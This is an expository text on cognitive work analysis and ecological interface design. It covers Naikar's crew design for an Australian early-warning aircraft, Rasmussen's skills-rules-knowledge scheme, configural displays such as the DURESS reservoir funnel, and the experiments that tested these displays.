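In social organisation and cooperation analysis, analysts study how people and machines could share this work. Naikar lists six criteria from Rasmussen and Vicente: competence, access to information and controls, the need to limit coordination, workload, safety and reliability, and compliance with rules. Different criteria lead to different ways of dividing the work. To spread the workload, one operator might watch the weather while another plans the route. If the radio link is unreliable, access to information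 becomes more important, and the aircraft's onboard software may have to choose the route.

A crew may need several arrangements, so analysts do not look for a single best one. Naikar cites a field study of US aircraft carriers by Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts. The ships formally had a rigid chain of command, but during complex operations the crews worked in a flat, changeable organisation in which junior people made critical decisions without asking for approval.

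Worker competencies analysis covers what the people in these roles must be able to do. Analysts use Rasmussen's skills, rules, knowledge (SRK) scheme, which separates practised movement, response to familiar cues, and reasoning from a model. Operators of this aircraft would need to recognise the signs of icing, know the rule for a lost radio link, and reason about fuel on a route they had never flown. The first two call for practice and drills, and the third calls for an understanding of the aircraft. Burns (2013), in *Cognitive Work Analysis*, adds social skills for teams. In her study of a hospital's mother-and-baby unit, coordinators had to be able to delegate, and nurses had to be able to listen and avoid friction.

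### What EID uses

In its original form, EID uses work domain analysis to decide what a display should contain and the SRK scheme to decide what form the display should take. EID takes the scheme from worker competencies analysis but doesn't require a study of what a particular group of operators can do. It leaves out the other three phases, which cover control tasks, strategies and social organisation.

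An ecological display for the surveillance flight would therefore show how wind, speed and fuel constrain one another. Its designer could not use the method to decide what to show most prominently during a landing, or which of two operators should see the fuel information. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged limits of this kind in 1992, writing that EID did not deal with adapting a display to its context, helping people keep track of where they are as they move between screens, or the dialogue between person and computer. They wanted designers to combine EID with work on those problems, and later researchers added task information to ecological displays.

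### A crew for an aircraft that nobody had built

Neelam Naikar and her colleagues at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation applied the method well beyond display design. Their best-documented case is an Airborne Early Warning and Control aircraft, whose crew watches a large area by radar and directs fighters. When they began, the Australian government intended to buy such an aircraft, but it existed only as a concept. They had no crew to observe, no similar aircraft to learn from, and too little technical detail to write out the tasks.

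The researchers analysed the work domain and the control tasks, and used the results to explore how a crew could divide the work. They proposed a team whose size, levels of command and roles could change during a mission. One version has seven people, six of them with more than one role. A deputy takes over administrative duties when the mission commander needs to concentrate. At other times the deputy can watch the radar picture, direct fighters, or relieve someone who needs a rest.

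The Royal Australian Air Force then adopted the team design, and the Defence Department changed the aircraft's technical specifications to suit it. The changes cost the government nothing because the department had not yet signed a contract with the manufacturer. The same research group used cognitive work analysis to evaluate competing design proposals for the aircraft, to set requirements for an F/A-18 fighter training system, and to plan training to help F-111 crews catch and recover from their own errors.

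These decisions show that the analysis was useful to people buying a system, but not that it produced a good crew. Experts on the aircraft judged the team design better than the others they had considered, but Naikar states that nobody tested it against an alternative. No simulator was available at the time, and even with the finished aircraft it would be hard to separate the effect of the crew's structure from that of its displays. The department took precautions in case the design proved unsuitable. None of the four defence projects that Naikar reviews included an experimental test.

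### Cost, time and validation

Practitioners agree that the method is demanding. Naikar and colleagues wrote in 2005 that it could be slow and laborious even for experts, and that it was mostly used by people who had helped develop it or could learn from someone who had. Experts also produced inconsistent results. Elix and Naikar report that the decision ladders for the early-warning aircraft described some decisions by the information they needed and others by the tasks that followed, so readers had to infer many of the decisions. They used the question format to fix this problem.

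One reply to the objection about cost is that a project can reuse the same model. Naikar and colleagues suggest keeping it up to date throughout a system's life so that it can inform displays, training, team design and upgrades. This makes sense for a warship or a power station that will run for decades, but much less sense for a small product that will change in a year.

Burns instead recommends doing only the phases that a project needs. She regards the method as a toolbox and considers a full analysis unrealistic in many cases. She recommends the first three phases for a single operator with a settled role. If a team's roles can change, she recommends team versions of those phases, plus an analysis of technical and social competencies. She also notes that many successful designs came from work domain analysis alone. Her advice is sensible, but it makes the value of the complete method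 harder to judge. Researchers neglected the last two phases for years, so they have less experience from which to judge what a designer loses by skipping them.

Validation is harder because nobody can check a model against every event it is supposed to cover, especially unanticipated ones. The usual test is to check whether the model contains everything that mattered in cases the analysts did not use to build it. Naikar and colleagues describe one such test by Burns, Bryant and Chalmers, in which naval experts worked through a training scenario and marked the parts of a shipboard command model that they used at each step. The model handled "in some way" every constraint the experts mentioned. But a model made of broad categories can easily meet that standard, and the experts already knew the scenario.

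Miller and Vicente used a tougher test, an incident at a petrochemical plant that was new to the operators and that the plant's experts had not anticipated. Their model could account for the incident's causes, the operators' actions and the effects, although they also found several things to improve. Naikar and colleagues accept that tests like these only establish that a model is valid for the cases tried, but see no better alternative. They recommend using a variety of cases, including novel ones, but records of novel events are hard to find within the span of a normal project.

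## Skills, rules and knowledge: three principles for displays

A designer can use an abstraction hierarchy to decide what to display, but must still choose whether to show the same readings as a table of numbers, a row of dials, a drawing or some other form. To guide that choice, Vicente and Rasmussen drew one design principle from each of the three levels of the skills, rules, knowledge (SRK) scheme.

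### One flowmeter, read three ways

Skill-based behaviour is practised movement that runs without conscious attention, such as cycling or handwriting. People who do it well usually can't explain how. Fast movements leave no time to notice an error and correct it, so the body has to run through a prepared pattern. In his 1983 paper on the scheme, Rasmussen cites an experiment by Pew in which people tracked a signal that swung to and fro. At a rate somewhere between one swing every two seconds and one every second, they stopped correcting errors and began to reproduce the pattern.

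In rule-based behaviour, a familiar situation reminds a person of a stored rule. They may have worked the rule out themselves, heard it from a colleague or read it in a manual, and they can usually state it. People keep a rule because it has worked before, and they may not know why it works.

People use knowledge-based behaviour when no rule fits. They have to decide on a goal, make a plan and test it, either on the real system or mentally. The name is slightly misleading, because following a rule takes knowledge too. "Knowledge" here means a mental model of how the system works.

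Rasmussen matched the three levels with three ways of reading information, which he called signals, signs and symbols. He illustrated them with a flowmeter on a pipe that has a valve:

- As a signal, the reading guides the hand. The operator is holding the flow at a set point and continuously corrects the gap between the needle and the mark.
- As a sign, the reading triggers a rule. If the valve is open and the needle is off the set point, adjust the flow. If the valve is closed and the meter still shows a flow, recalibrate the meter.
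- As a symbol, the reading stands for something in the pipe. The operator has recalibrated the meter, and it still shows a flow with the valve closed. The rules have run out, so the operator has to think about where fluid could be going, and may suspect a leak.

The same instrument can be read as a signal, a sign or a symbol. According to Rasmussen, the difference generally lies in what the reader intends and expects, not in the form of the display. Simple examples can hide this by assigning each display to one category. Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026), a blog post by a software engineer, gives a thermometer as an example of a signal, a traffic light as a sign and an error log as a set of symbols. Its other example of a signal is the small dashboard arrow that shows which side of the car the fuel tank is on. But a driver who uses the arrow to choose which side of the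 pump to park on is treating it as a sign, because it selects an action. Similarly, an engineer who has seen the same error message fifty times may treat it as a sign and restart the server without thinking about what the message means.

People find it hard to stop looking for a rule and start reasoning. Rasmussen quotes Craig Faust, an operator at Three Mile Island, who testified that the crew "were still trying to determine which procedure to go by", although no procedure existed for their situation.

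### Why let operators see a problem instead of calculating it?

Vicente and Rasmussen group skill-based and rule-based behaviour as perception, and contrast both with analysis. Perception is fast and effortless and takes in many things at once, while analysis is slow, goes one step at a time and strains memory, which makes it more prone to error. But perception works only when people have learned what to look for, whereas analysis can cope with something new.

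EID gives operators an alternative to relying only on the slow and fallible method in an unanticipated event, because even a new fault breaks familiar constraints. Operators who watch the relation between inflow, outflow and volume on the screen every day can see that something is wrong without calculating, though they may still have to reason about the cause.

Vicente and Rasmussen's argument depends on perception being reliable, and they support this with an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik. He asked people to judge the size of an object, either by eye or by calculation. Judgements by eye were rarely exact but clustered around the right answer. More of the people who calculated were exactly right, but the standard deviation of their answers was over ten times as large because some had used the wrong rule.

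In *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, Sundh, Collsiöö and colleagues (2020) ran a similar comparison with 46 people in Uppsala. One group received the base and height of a triangle as numbers, another saw the triangle, and a third saw an irregular blob. Everyone estimated 25 areas, twice each. The researchers fitted a line relating each person's estimates to the true areas and measured how often the answers missed it. The median share of answers that missed the line was 5% in the number group, 86% in the triangle group and 92% in the blob group. People who missed less often tended to miss by more, as Brunswik had found.

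But the people who judged by eye, though they avoided wild errors, were badly biased. Their median line for the blobs was 2 plus half the true area, so a blob of 20 square centimetres would be estimated at about 12. For the group with numbers, the median line matched the true areas exactly. A display designer should therefore ask operators for visual judgements that people make well, which do not include estimating irregular areas.

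Vicente and Rasmussen also cite a study of expert highway engineers by Hammond and colleagues. The engineers' intuitive judgements were often more accurate than their analytical ones once the researchers had removed the effect of unsystematic errors. That correction favours intuition, because intuitive errors are mostly unsystematic. Vicente and Rasmussen warn against generalising from these studies, and say only that conditions in complex plants suit perception.

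Counting rule-based behaviour as perception raises a further difficulty. In *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, Sundh, Millroth and colleagues (2025) discuss a well-known puzzle: if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? In one experiment, about 60% of people answered 10 cents, a third correctly answered 5 cents, and few gave any other answer. Sundh and colleagues suggest that people get the wrong answer by applying a simple but mistaken rule exactly. Operators who apply rules to a display could fail in the same way, giving a precise response that is completely wrong. Brunswik's result is therefore better evidence for judging by eye than for following rules.

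### People go by what the display shows

Vicente and Rasmussen next claim that people prefer to rely on perception even when the display does not support it. Some of the evidence comes from interviews with successful experts. Gary Klein and his colleagues asked people in firefighting, military operations and engineering design about more than a hundred non-routine decisions, and found that experts often recognised what to do without comparing options. But unlike a firefighter, who can see the fire, a plant operator depends on instruments.

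In a 1981 experiment closer to plant work, Erik Hollnagel studied control engineers as they supervised a complex process through displays that showed only part of it. They tended to disregard how the process worked and go by the look of the displays, often treating the plant as if it had the physical structure that the screen suggested. Vicente and Rasmussen warn that operators with this habit can forget properties that the screen leaves out, rely on cues that fail in new situations, and treat connected subsystems as independent if no display shows the connection. Since the participants were engineers, Vicente and Rasmussen doubt that ignorance explains the result. They do not report how often the engineers behaved this way.

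A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways something can go wrong into branches. In *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave participants trees for a car that won't start. One group's tree had seven branches, including the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". Another group's tree lacked three of these branches. Participants imagined 100 such failures and estimated how many belonged under each branch. If the first group put 40 failures under the three branches missing from the second tree, the second group should have added about 40 to "all other problems". Both students and experienced garage mechanics added too few. A reminder to consider missing causes reduced the error but did not remove it.

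Vicente and Rasmussen report that expertise made no difference to this tendency. In a later paper, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject adjusted better for the missing branches, though still not fully. The cause is also open to dispute. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations. Roughly, people may fail to think of causes they cannot see (availability), may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or may trust the tree to be complete (credibility). None of these requires a general preference for perception, so the study better supports the narrower claim that people tend to neglect whatever a diagram leaves out.

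Smith's study of management decisions points to a more serious risk. People who received a deliberately incomplete decision tree did worse than people who received no diagram. Vicente and Rasmussen cite this result against conventional displays, but it applies to EID too. If an ecological display omits an important constraint, operators may trust it more than they would trust a row of gauges, which nobody mistakes for a full picture of the plant.

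Even a good display cannot guarantee that operators will rely on perception, because the level they use also depends on their experience and the difficulty of the task. A display should therefore support all three levels without forcing operators to a higher one than the task requires. Rasmussen and Vicente (1988), in *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design*, had already stated this as the basic goal of EID.

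### Three principles and one reservoir

The three principles, in plain words, are:

- For skills, let operators act directly on the display, and group its small parts into larger patterns in the way that people group small movements into larger ones.
- For rules, give each constraint its own cue, and keep the link between them consistent.
- For knowledge, show the work domain as an abstraction hierarchy, so that operators can reason from the screen instead of from memory.

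Reservoir 1 of DURESS, a simulated plant with two heated reservoirs, illustrates what each principle requires. Under the first, the operator changes the heater's setting by dragging it with a mouse instead of typing a command, so the hand's movement stays tied to what the operator sees. The way the display groups parts also matters, because people work in larger units as they gain practice. A beginner at the piano reads and plays single notes, while an experienced player reads a group of notes and plays it as one movement. Similarly, a designer could draw the flows through the reservoir's two inlet valves as segments of a single bar. A new operator would adjust each segment, while a practised one would aim for the total and move both valves in a single routine.

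The second principle requires a visible cue for the water balance and another for the energy balance. A designer can make these cues from emergent features, which are visual properties that appear only when people see the parts of a graphic together. Vicente and Rasmussen cite as indirect support an experiment by Kaplan and Simon, in which people found an insight puzzle much easier to solve when its critical feature was conspicuous.

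The third principle requires the screen to show the 40 °C goal, the two balances, the flows and the equipment settings, along with their relations. An operator considering closing a valve can then trace the likely effects on volume, temperature and the other reservoir. Vicente and Rasmussen call this an externalized mental model. They cite work by Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon on versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, in which a visible representation helped people by reducing what they had to remember.

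Adding a picture is not enough by itself to help people solve a problem. Gick and Holyoak found that a diagram did not help people solve Duncker's X-ray problem, which asks how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. Beveridge and Parkins later improved performance on the same problem with a diagram that made the critical features easy to see.

### Procedural traps

A procedural trap is a new situation in which operators follow a rule that normally works but now fails, as the Three Mile Island crew did with the pressurizer level. Conventional displays make such traps more likely because their cues match the plant's state only under certain conditions, and the displays don't show when those conditions no longer hold.

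A mild example can occur in DURESS. The rule of setting the first heater in proportion to demand works only if the water arrives at 10 °C. If the water arrives at 15 °C one day and demand hasn't changed, an operator following the rule leaves the heater alone. The heater still warms the water by 30 degrees, so the reservoir drifts up towards 45 °C.

Suppose the display shows the energy entering the reservoir, from the water and the heater, beside the energy leaving it. The operator can then follow a different rule, which is to keep the two amounts equal once the volume is steady and the temperature is at 40 °C. If the incoming water gets warmer, the display shows more energy entering, and the operator turns the heater down. This rule is as easy to follow as the old one, but it works at any inlet temperature up to the goal because it comes from the conservation of energy. The operator gets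 much of the benefit of reasoning from physics while only responding to a cue.

Such cues can make traps rarer but cannot rule them out, so Vicente and Rasmussen's claim that they will uniquely define the state of the system is too strong. If the reservoir's insulation came off, heat would escape through the walls, and an operator who kept the two displayed amounts equal would let the water cool. The display would show the temperature falling while the energy flows appeared to balance, but a faulty sensor could produce the same pattern. The operator would have to work out which had happened, and the third principle is meant for this kind of problem.

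### How many designers use the scheme?

The SRK scheme has influenced practice less than its place in the theory suggests. McIlroy and Stanton (2015), in *Ecological interface design two decades on*, reviewed applications of EID published since 1992 and found that 40% did not cite the scheme. Designers also varied in how they used work domain analysis, and some added other phases of cognitive work analysis.

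Citations are only a rough measure of use. A designer may let operators drag a valve on the screen without mentioning Rasmussen, or cite him and then choose the graphics by taste. McIlroy and Stanton note the method's flexibility but ask researchers to state which parts they applied and what they changed. Without that information, a successful trial of an "ecological" display may show that operators benefited from the extra variables on the screen but give little evidence for the principles meant to determine how those variables were displayed.

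## Turning constraints into visible shapes

EID's second principle requires a visible cue for every constraint but doesn't specify what the cue should look like. Vicente and Rasmussen looked for guidance in ecological psychology, from which the method takes its name.

### Gibson and Brunswik

The American psychologist James J. Gibson argued that people see what their surroundings allow them to do, without first working it out from simpler measurements. He called this direct perception and called the possibilities for action affordances. A ledge at knee height affords sitting, for example, and a wide gap affords passage. On his account, direct perception works because the light reaching the eye contains invariants, which are patterns that stay the same as a person moves and that correspond to something in the world. When a driver heads straight for a tree, everything else in view streams outward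 from it, so the driver can see where the car is going without estimating any distances.

Egon Brunswik also insisted that psychologists study a person and an environment together, but he was less hopeful about the information available, because he thought most cues only tend to accompany the things they indicate. The pressurizer level at Three Mile Island was such a cue, reliable only until steam formed. An ecological display is meant to replace such cues with ones as reliable as the laws governing the plant.

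Vicente and Rasmussen borrow the psychologist Sverker Runeson's distinction between "rote" and "smart" instruments. A ruler is a rote instrument that measures only length, so anyone who wants the area of a triangle must also know the formula and calculate it. A polar planimeter is a smart instrument that gives the area of any figure directly when the user traces its outline, but it is no use for most other jobs. A control room with one indicator per sensor gives operators the equivalent of rulers. Vicente and Rasmussen want designers to build displays that work like planimeters and directly show what matters, such as whether a tank is gaining or losing water.

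### What the designer has to supply

A walker or driver can perceive invariants directly, but nobody can see the energy balance inside a pipe. The designer has to decide which relations matter, measure the variables and invent a shape that shows those relations. Vicente and Rasmussen call this inverse ecological optics. Gibson asked what people could learn from the light around them, whereas the designer starts with what operators need to learn and works back to a display.

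Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that the analogy with natural vision holds less well here. Someone who doubts what they see in the street can walk closer or look from another angle, but infra-red goggles show shapes without colours, and looking harder won't bring the colours back. Gibson had noted that people who rely on instruments cannot test what they see and must trust whoever extracted the invariants. Vicente and Rasmussen amend this to "You have to trust the designer" for a control room.

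Another difference, probably as important, is that drivers learn what an expanding scene means by moving through the world from infancy, whereas the meaning of a line on a screen is a convention. Operators have to learn it from instruction or practice before they can see the plant's state "directly".

### Eight readings in one octagon

A configural display combines several variables so that their relation appears as a shape. In the polar display, a familiar example, eight spokes radiate from a centre, each showing one variable, and a line joins the eight readings. The designer scales each spoke so that its normal value lies the same distance from the centre, which makes the outline a regular octagon when every reading is normal. Suppose the normal pressure, 150 bar, lies 5 centimetres from the centre on a scale that starts at zero. If the pressure drifts down to 120 bar, its corner moves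 in to 4 centimetres and the octagon has a dent.

The symmetry is an emergent feature because no single spoke has it. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente point out that the same graphic gives physical information through the length of each spoke and functional information through the symmetry of the whole.

The octagon suits a plant that runs for months in one steady state. It would work badly for DURESS, the simulated plant with two heated reservoirs, because the users keep changing their demand for water. The flows have no single normal value, so the octagon would lose its symmetry whenever demand changed, even if nothing had failed. The octagon also doesn't show that two particular flows should be equal, which requires a shape that follows from the plant's equations.

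### The reservoir as a funnel

Vicente and Rasmussen drew such a shape for the water balance of each DURESS reservoir. A horizontal bar at the top shows the inflow, and another at the bottom shows the outflow. Both start from the same left edge and use the same scale. A vertical scale at the side shows the volume, and a straight line joins the right-hand ends of the two bars. If the inflow bar has length x, the outflow bar has length y and the bars are a height h apart, the line leans away from the vertical by

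lean = (x − y) / h

Since h is fixed, the lean is proportional to the rate at which the volume should be changing. Suppose that 1 centimetre stands for 1 litre a minute and the bars are 5 centimetres apart:

- With 6 litres a minute flowing in and 6 flowing out, the line is vertical and the volume should be steady.
- With 8 flowing in and 6 flowing out, the top of the line is 2 centimetres to the right of the bottom, a lean of 22 degrees. The reservoir should be gaining 2 litres a minute.
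- With 6 flowing in and 10 flowing out, the top is 4 centimetres to the left of the bottom, a lean of 39 degrees. The reservoir should be losing 4 litres a minute, so 60 litres would last a quarter of an hour.

Vicente and Rasmussen compare the figure to a funnel whose contents run out when the bottom is wider than the top. The angle is only a rough guide to the size of the imbalance, because going from 2 litres to 4 does not double the angle. An operator who wants the amount should compare the ends of the line.

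A leak doesn't tilt the line, because the escaping water appears in neither bar. The operator has to notice that a falling level is inconsistent with a vertical line. A leak of 2 litres a minute would lower the level by only 2% of a 100-litre scale each minute, which is easy to miss at a glance. The graphic puts all the evidence in one place, but this broken constraint becomes visible over several minutes instead of immediately distorting the figure.

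The energy balance has a graphic of the same design, with the top bar shaded light for energy that arrives with the water and dark for energy from the heater. A third graphic, between the two balances, shows temperature with a sloping line that gets steeper as the reservoir fills. Another line runs horizontally from the level of stored energy to the sloping line, then turns down to a temperature scale.

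If energy is measured in litres multiplied by degrees, 60 litres at 40 °C hold 2,400 units. Pouring in 20 litres of water at 10 °C all at once raises the energy to 2,600 units. The volume is now 80 litres, so the sloping line is steeper, and the path from the energy level comes down at 2,600/80, or 32.5 °C. Operators can see from this that it helps to settle the volume first, because the energy level that gives 40 °C keeps changing until the slope stops moving.

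This display shows operators the plant at every level of the abstraction hierarchy, but they can act on the plant only through individual valves, pumps and heaters. Vicente and Rasmussen suggest that a future operator might adjust a whole balance and let the computer set the components. They expect this to be difficult, because a change to one function could disturb another that uses the same equipment.

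### Boiling on a temperature-entropy plot

DURESS is a simplified laboratory system, but a display built on similar ideas already existed for nuclear power stations. The engineer Leo Beltracchi based it on the Rankine cycle, in which a steam plant heats water, boils it, expands the steam through a turbine and condenses it. His display plots the cycle with temperature on the vertical axis and entropy on the horizontal. For this purpose, entropy is a quantity that rises as water absorbs heat and falls as water releases it.

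A dome-shaped curve on such a plot separates liquid water on its left from steam on its right, with a mixture of the two underneath. In a simple cycle, the water traces a closed loop. It climbs the left side of the dome as it warms, runs level across as it boils, drops as the steam expands through the turbine, and runs level back as it condenses. In an ideal cycle, the area inside the loop equals the work each kilogram of water delivers. People estimate irregular areas badly, so operators would still want the output as a number. But a misshapen loop could show them which stage had changed.

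In a pressurized water reactor, the reactor's water flows in a separate loop and should not boil. On the same axes, its boiling point at the current pressure is a horizontal line across the dome, and the safety margin is the gap between that line and the water's actual temperature. At the normal pressure of Three Mile Island's Unit 2, about 2,155 pounds per square inch, water boils at roughly 340 °C, so water at 300 °C has a margin of about 40 degrees. As the pressure falls, the line drops, and at about 1,250 pounds per square inch it reaches 300 °C and the water starts to boil. Vicente and Rasmussen cite Beltracchi's display as the kind of cue the Three Mile Island crew needed, because it reflects the physics of the plant and doesn't depend on the pressurizer level.

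Vicente and Rasmussen report that a working plant installed a version of the display and that its operators received it well. The operators' approval shows that the idea was practical, but it isn't evidence that they diagnosed faults better.

### Is it the shape or the closeness that helps?

The psychologist Christopher Wickens offered a different account of why combined graphics work. According to his proximity compatibility principle, readings that people must combine for a task should be close together on the display, whether in position, in colour or as parts of one object, while readings they consider singly should be further apart. If a task requires three variables together, the principle favours a triangle whose shape depends on all three over three separate bars. *Proximity Compatibility and Information Display* (Andre and Wickens, 1989) applied the principle to aircraft stalls and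 examined the effects of spacing and colour.

Buttigieg, Sanderson and Flach (1988), in *Object vs Separate Displays for Process Failure Detection*, tested this and got the opposite result. People did better with a bar graph than with a triangle, provided that the bar graph had a strong emergent feature tied to the relation they were monitoring. To see how bars can have such a feature, suppose that the output of a healthy process is the average of its two inputs. If the output bar is between the input bars, readings of 4, 6 and 8 form a straight line along the tops, and a faulty output of 7 bends the line. If the designer moves the output bar to the end and keeps the same spacing, the healthy pattern becomes 4, 8, 6, which looks no more regular than a faulty one.

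Sanderson, Flach and colleagues (1989), in *Object Displays Do Not Always Support Better Integrated Task Performance*, reported two studies in which they could not replicate or generalise earlier results from Wickens and his colleagues favouring object displays. They concluded that object displays have an advantage only under limited conditions.

Three years later, the emergent-features account also failed a test. Sanderson, Haskell and Flach (1992), in *The Complex Role of Perceptual Organization in Visual Display Design Theory*, compared a display whose emergent feature matched the task with two alternatives, and found no difference in how quickly or accurately people detected failures. The participants may not have discovered what the feature meant, so in a second experiment the researchers explained it and advised people how to use it. Detection speed then differed between the displays,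 but people were not fastest with the one whose feature matched the task. The researchers suspect that people grouped the parts of the graphics in some other way, which overrode the intended pattern.

This is awkward for EID, because a designer can derive the right relation from physics, draw it correctly and explain it, and another picture may still work better. The 1992 result doesn't prove the proximity principle right, but it means that designers have to test a shape on people as well as justify it in theory. The two accounts also agree about much of the DURESS display, which joins inflow and outflow in a single figure. Wickens's principle has the practical advantage that a designer can use it to group readings on a crowded screen without knowing any equations.

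### Shapes that mean something, and shapes that don't

Bennett and Flach (1992), in *Graphical Displays*, argue that research on attention and vision cannot determine which display is best, because people's tasks come from the domain and not from visual features alone. A good display depends on semantic mapping, the match between a graphic's features and the domain facts they represent. *Graphical Interfaces to Complex Systems* (1992) states this as a rule that the geometric constraints of a good display reflect the functional constraints of the process. The DURESS funnel follows this rule because its line can be vertical only when the two flows are equal.

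If the outflow bar had half the scale of the inflow bar, the line would be just as conspicuous, but it would be vertical when 6 litres a minute flowed in and 12 flowed out. One of the DURESS experiments tested what happens when the scales are distorted. The polar display can mislead even when its scales are correct. If all eight readings fall by a fifth, the octagon shrinks but stays symmetrical, and an operator who checks only the symmetry will think nothing is wrong.

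A conspicuous feature can also suggest something false. Vicente and Rasmussen describe children who learn about whole numbers from a line with evenly spaced marks. When they later use the line for other numbers, some believe that there are no numbers, or only one, between neighbouring marks. The marks are the most visible thing on the line, so the children treat them as the numbers themselves. An operator who reads meaning into a prominent but irrelevant shape may be worse off than with plain figures, which don't suggest a pattern.

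Combining variables could also hide the individual readings, which operators need too. Bennett and Flach reviewed the evidence on whether one display can show both the combined information and the individual readings, and cautiously concluded that the results do not rule it out. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?*, a 2018 post on John Flach's blog, gives the example of a heart-disease display that shows doctors the patient's total risk, the clinical values behind it, such as cholesterol and blood pressure, and how much each contributes.

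### The user's beliefs or the domain's structure?

Many designers try to match a display to the way its users already think. At Three Mile Island, that approach might have led to a larger and clearer gauge for the pressurizer level. EID designers match the display to the domain and expect the users' thinking to follow. *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* gives the example of a landing display that shows pilots the aircraft's energy. Most pilots doubted it would help. The idea came from engineers, who had found that automatic controls were more stable when they used energy as feedback.

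Interviews with operators are a valuable part of the analysis, according to the same post, but usually not enough on their own. *An Ecological Approach to Interface Design* (Flach, Vicente and colleagues, 1998) similarly presents a framework that starts from the work and gives supporting roles to designs that start from the technology, the user or the control problem.

The case for overriding users' beliefs is strongest where engineers have a well-tested model, as they do for water and heat, because a display that shapes people's thinking will also pass on the designer's mistakes. The case also depends on the users. Vicente and Rasmussen had in mind operators who are rigorously trained and work with the same display every day. Someone who uses a system twice a year has little time to learn a new way of seeing it, and may be better served by a display that fits what they already believe.

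## The DURESS experiments

For about a decade, Vicente and his colleagues tested whether people run DURESS better with an ecological display than with a conventional one. The conventional display, called P for physical, is a mimic display that shows the equipment settings and the values the operator has to keep on target. The ecological display, called P+F for physical plus functional, shows all of this and adds the mass and energy balances as funnel-shaped graphics. Because P+F both adds information and draws it as shapes, it is hard to tell which difference is responsible when people perform better with P+F.

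### Experts, novices and impossible physics

In the first experiment, people watched the plant but did not control it. Vicente (1991), in *Supporting knowledge-based behavior through ecological interface design*, borrowed his method from research on expertise and memory. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but they lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. As an equivalent of the random chessboard, Vicente used runs of DURESS in which the readings broke the laws of physics. For example, a reservoir might fill up while more water left it than entered. In other runs, the plant worked normally or had a single fault.

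After each run, participants recalled the final value of every variable and said what state the plant was in. Some participants were "theoretical experts", who knew the physics of heat and flowing water, and others were novices. Vicente wanted them to reason about the plant instead of reacting to familiar cues, so he made those cues hard to learn. Participants saw each run for only 25 to 30 seconds, had one session to get used to each display, and never found out whether they were right. Nobody trained them in diagnosis or told them which faults to expect.

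People diagnosed the plant better with P+F than with P, but the advantage was mainly among experts. Vicente and Rasmussen explain this as a better match between the display and the expert's mental model. The explanation is reasonable but slightly awkward for a method meant to put the model on the screen. If people need to know that mass is conserved before they can use a picture of the mass balance, the picture can remind them of the principle but can't replace training. Vicente and Rasmussen saw the problem and planned to give novices long practice with one display or the other.

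*Supporting operator problem solving through ecological interface design* (Vicente, Christoffersen and Pereklita, 1995) reported this comparison and a second experiment on how people search for a fault. People who diagnosed faults well with P+F tended to start with the plant's purposes and balances and work down to individual components, as the theory predicts. But previous experience with DURESS predicted success more reliably than any other background variable, so the good diagnosticians may have searched this way because they already knew the plant. They were also using a display that set out those levels for them.

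### Weeks and months at the controls

In later experiments, people operated the plant themselves, in a version called DURESS II. Pawlak and Vicente (1996), in *Inducing effective operator control through ecological interface design*, followed two groups for four weeks. The groups performed equally well in normal operation. When faults occurred, the group using the P+F interface detected them faster and diagnosed them more accurately.

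Pawlak and Vicente also had participants do a second task while running the plant. The results suggested that P took up more of their verbal capacity and P+F more of their spatial capacity. An operator might therefore find it harder to watch P+F while reading a map than while talking on the radio. The study also found a weakness in P+F, which shows the plant's present state but not its history. An operator looking for a slow leak, for example, needs to know how much water the reservoir held a few minutes ago.

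Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente then ran a six-month study in which participants controlled the plant for about an hour a day. They started the plant, adjusted it, shut it down, and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports that people with the ecological display detected and compensated for faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately, but that individuals differed substantially. At the end of the study, the two groups swapped displays.

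Six months of practice is far more than most laboratory studies of displays provide, and it addresses the concern that an unfamiliar display might look good or bad merely because it is new. The trade-off was a very small sample of six people, three with each display. Even if the display had no effect, the three people using P+F would take the top three places by chance one time in 20, barring ties. With groups this small, one unusually able or careless person can also shift a group's average substantially.

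Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente (1998), in *A longitudinal study of the effects of ecological interface design*, studied what participants had learned about how the plant works. The ecological display could lead to well-organised knowledge and better performance, but only in people who thought about the feedback. Those who took a superficial approach to learning could end up with shallow knowledge and poor performance, even with the balances on the screen every day. This fits the earlier difference between experts and novices, since in both cases people needed some understanding or effort of their own to benefit from the display.

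In 1996, *Human Factors* published the group's paper on how participants acquired skill over the six months, together with a critique by Maddox and a reply from the three researchers.

### Better at everything, or better at adapting?

The fault studies favour P+F, but EID's more specific claim is that an ecological display helps people adapt to novelty. Hajdukiewicz and Vicente pointed out that the earlier results, including those from their own laboratory, could not establish this.

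Suppose people take 10 minutes to start a plant with display A and 15 minutes with display B, and a change to the plant raises these times to 12 and 18 minutes. An experimenter who times people only on the changed plant will find a clear advantage for A. But people with A were already faster before the change, and both times rose by 20%, so they adapted no better than people with B.

Statisticians call an overall advantage of this kind a main effect. To show that A helps people adapt, the experimenter needs an interaction, in which the effect of the change depends on the display. If the times had risen from 10 to 12 minutes with A and from 15 to 21 with B, the change would have slowed people by 20% with A and 40% with B. The familiar and novel trials also have to match in every other respect, such as the demand for water, or a difference in difficulty could produce the same pattern.

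Pawlak and Vicente's results may not show an interaction between display and operating condition, even though the displays were equal in normal operation and unequal during faults. The comparison is between speed in normal operation and accuracy in diagnosing faults, and diagnostic accuracy can't be measured when there is no fault. A display might also improve diagnosis without changing how much a fault disrupts control. Faults also affect operators unequally. For example, an operator who supplies both reservoirs from stream A may never notice a jammed valve in stream B.

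None of this would matter much to a plant owner, who benefits when operators find leaks sooner, whether or not the display also helps during normal operation. The interaction matters for the theory, because without it the experiments might show only that P+F is a better display in general.

### Changing how fast the plant responds

Hajdukiewicz and Vicente designed their first experiment to test for the interaction. They changed how quickly all the components responded, instead of breaking one, so that everyone faced the same disturbance whatever they were doing.

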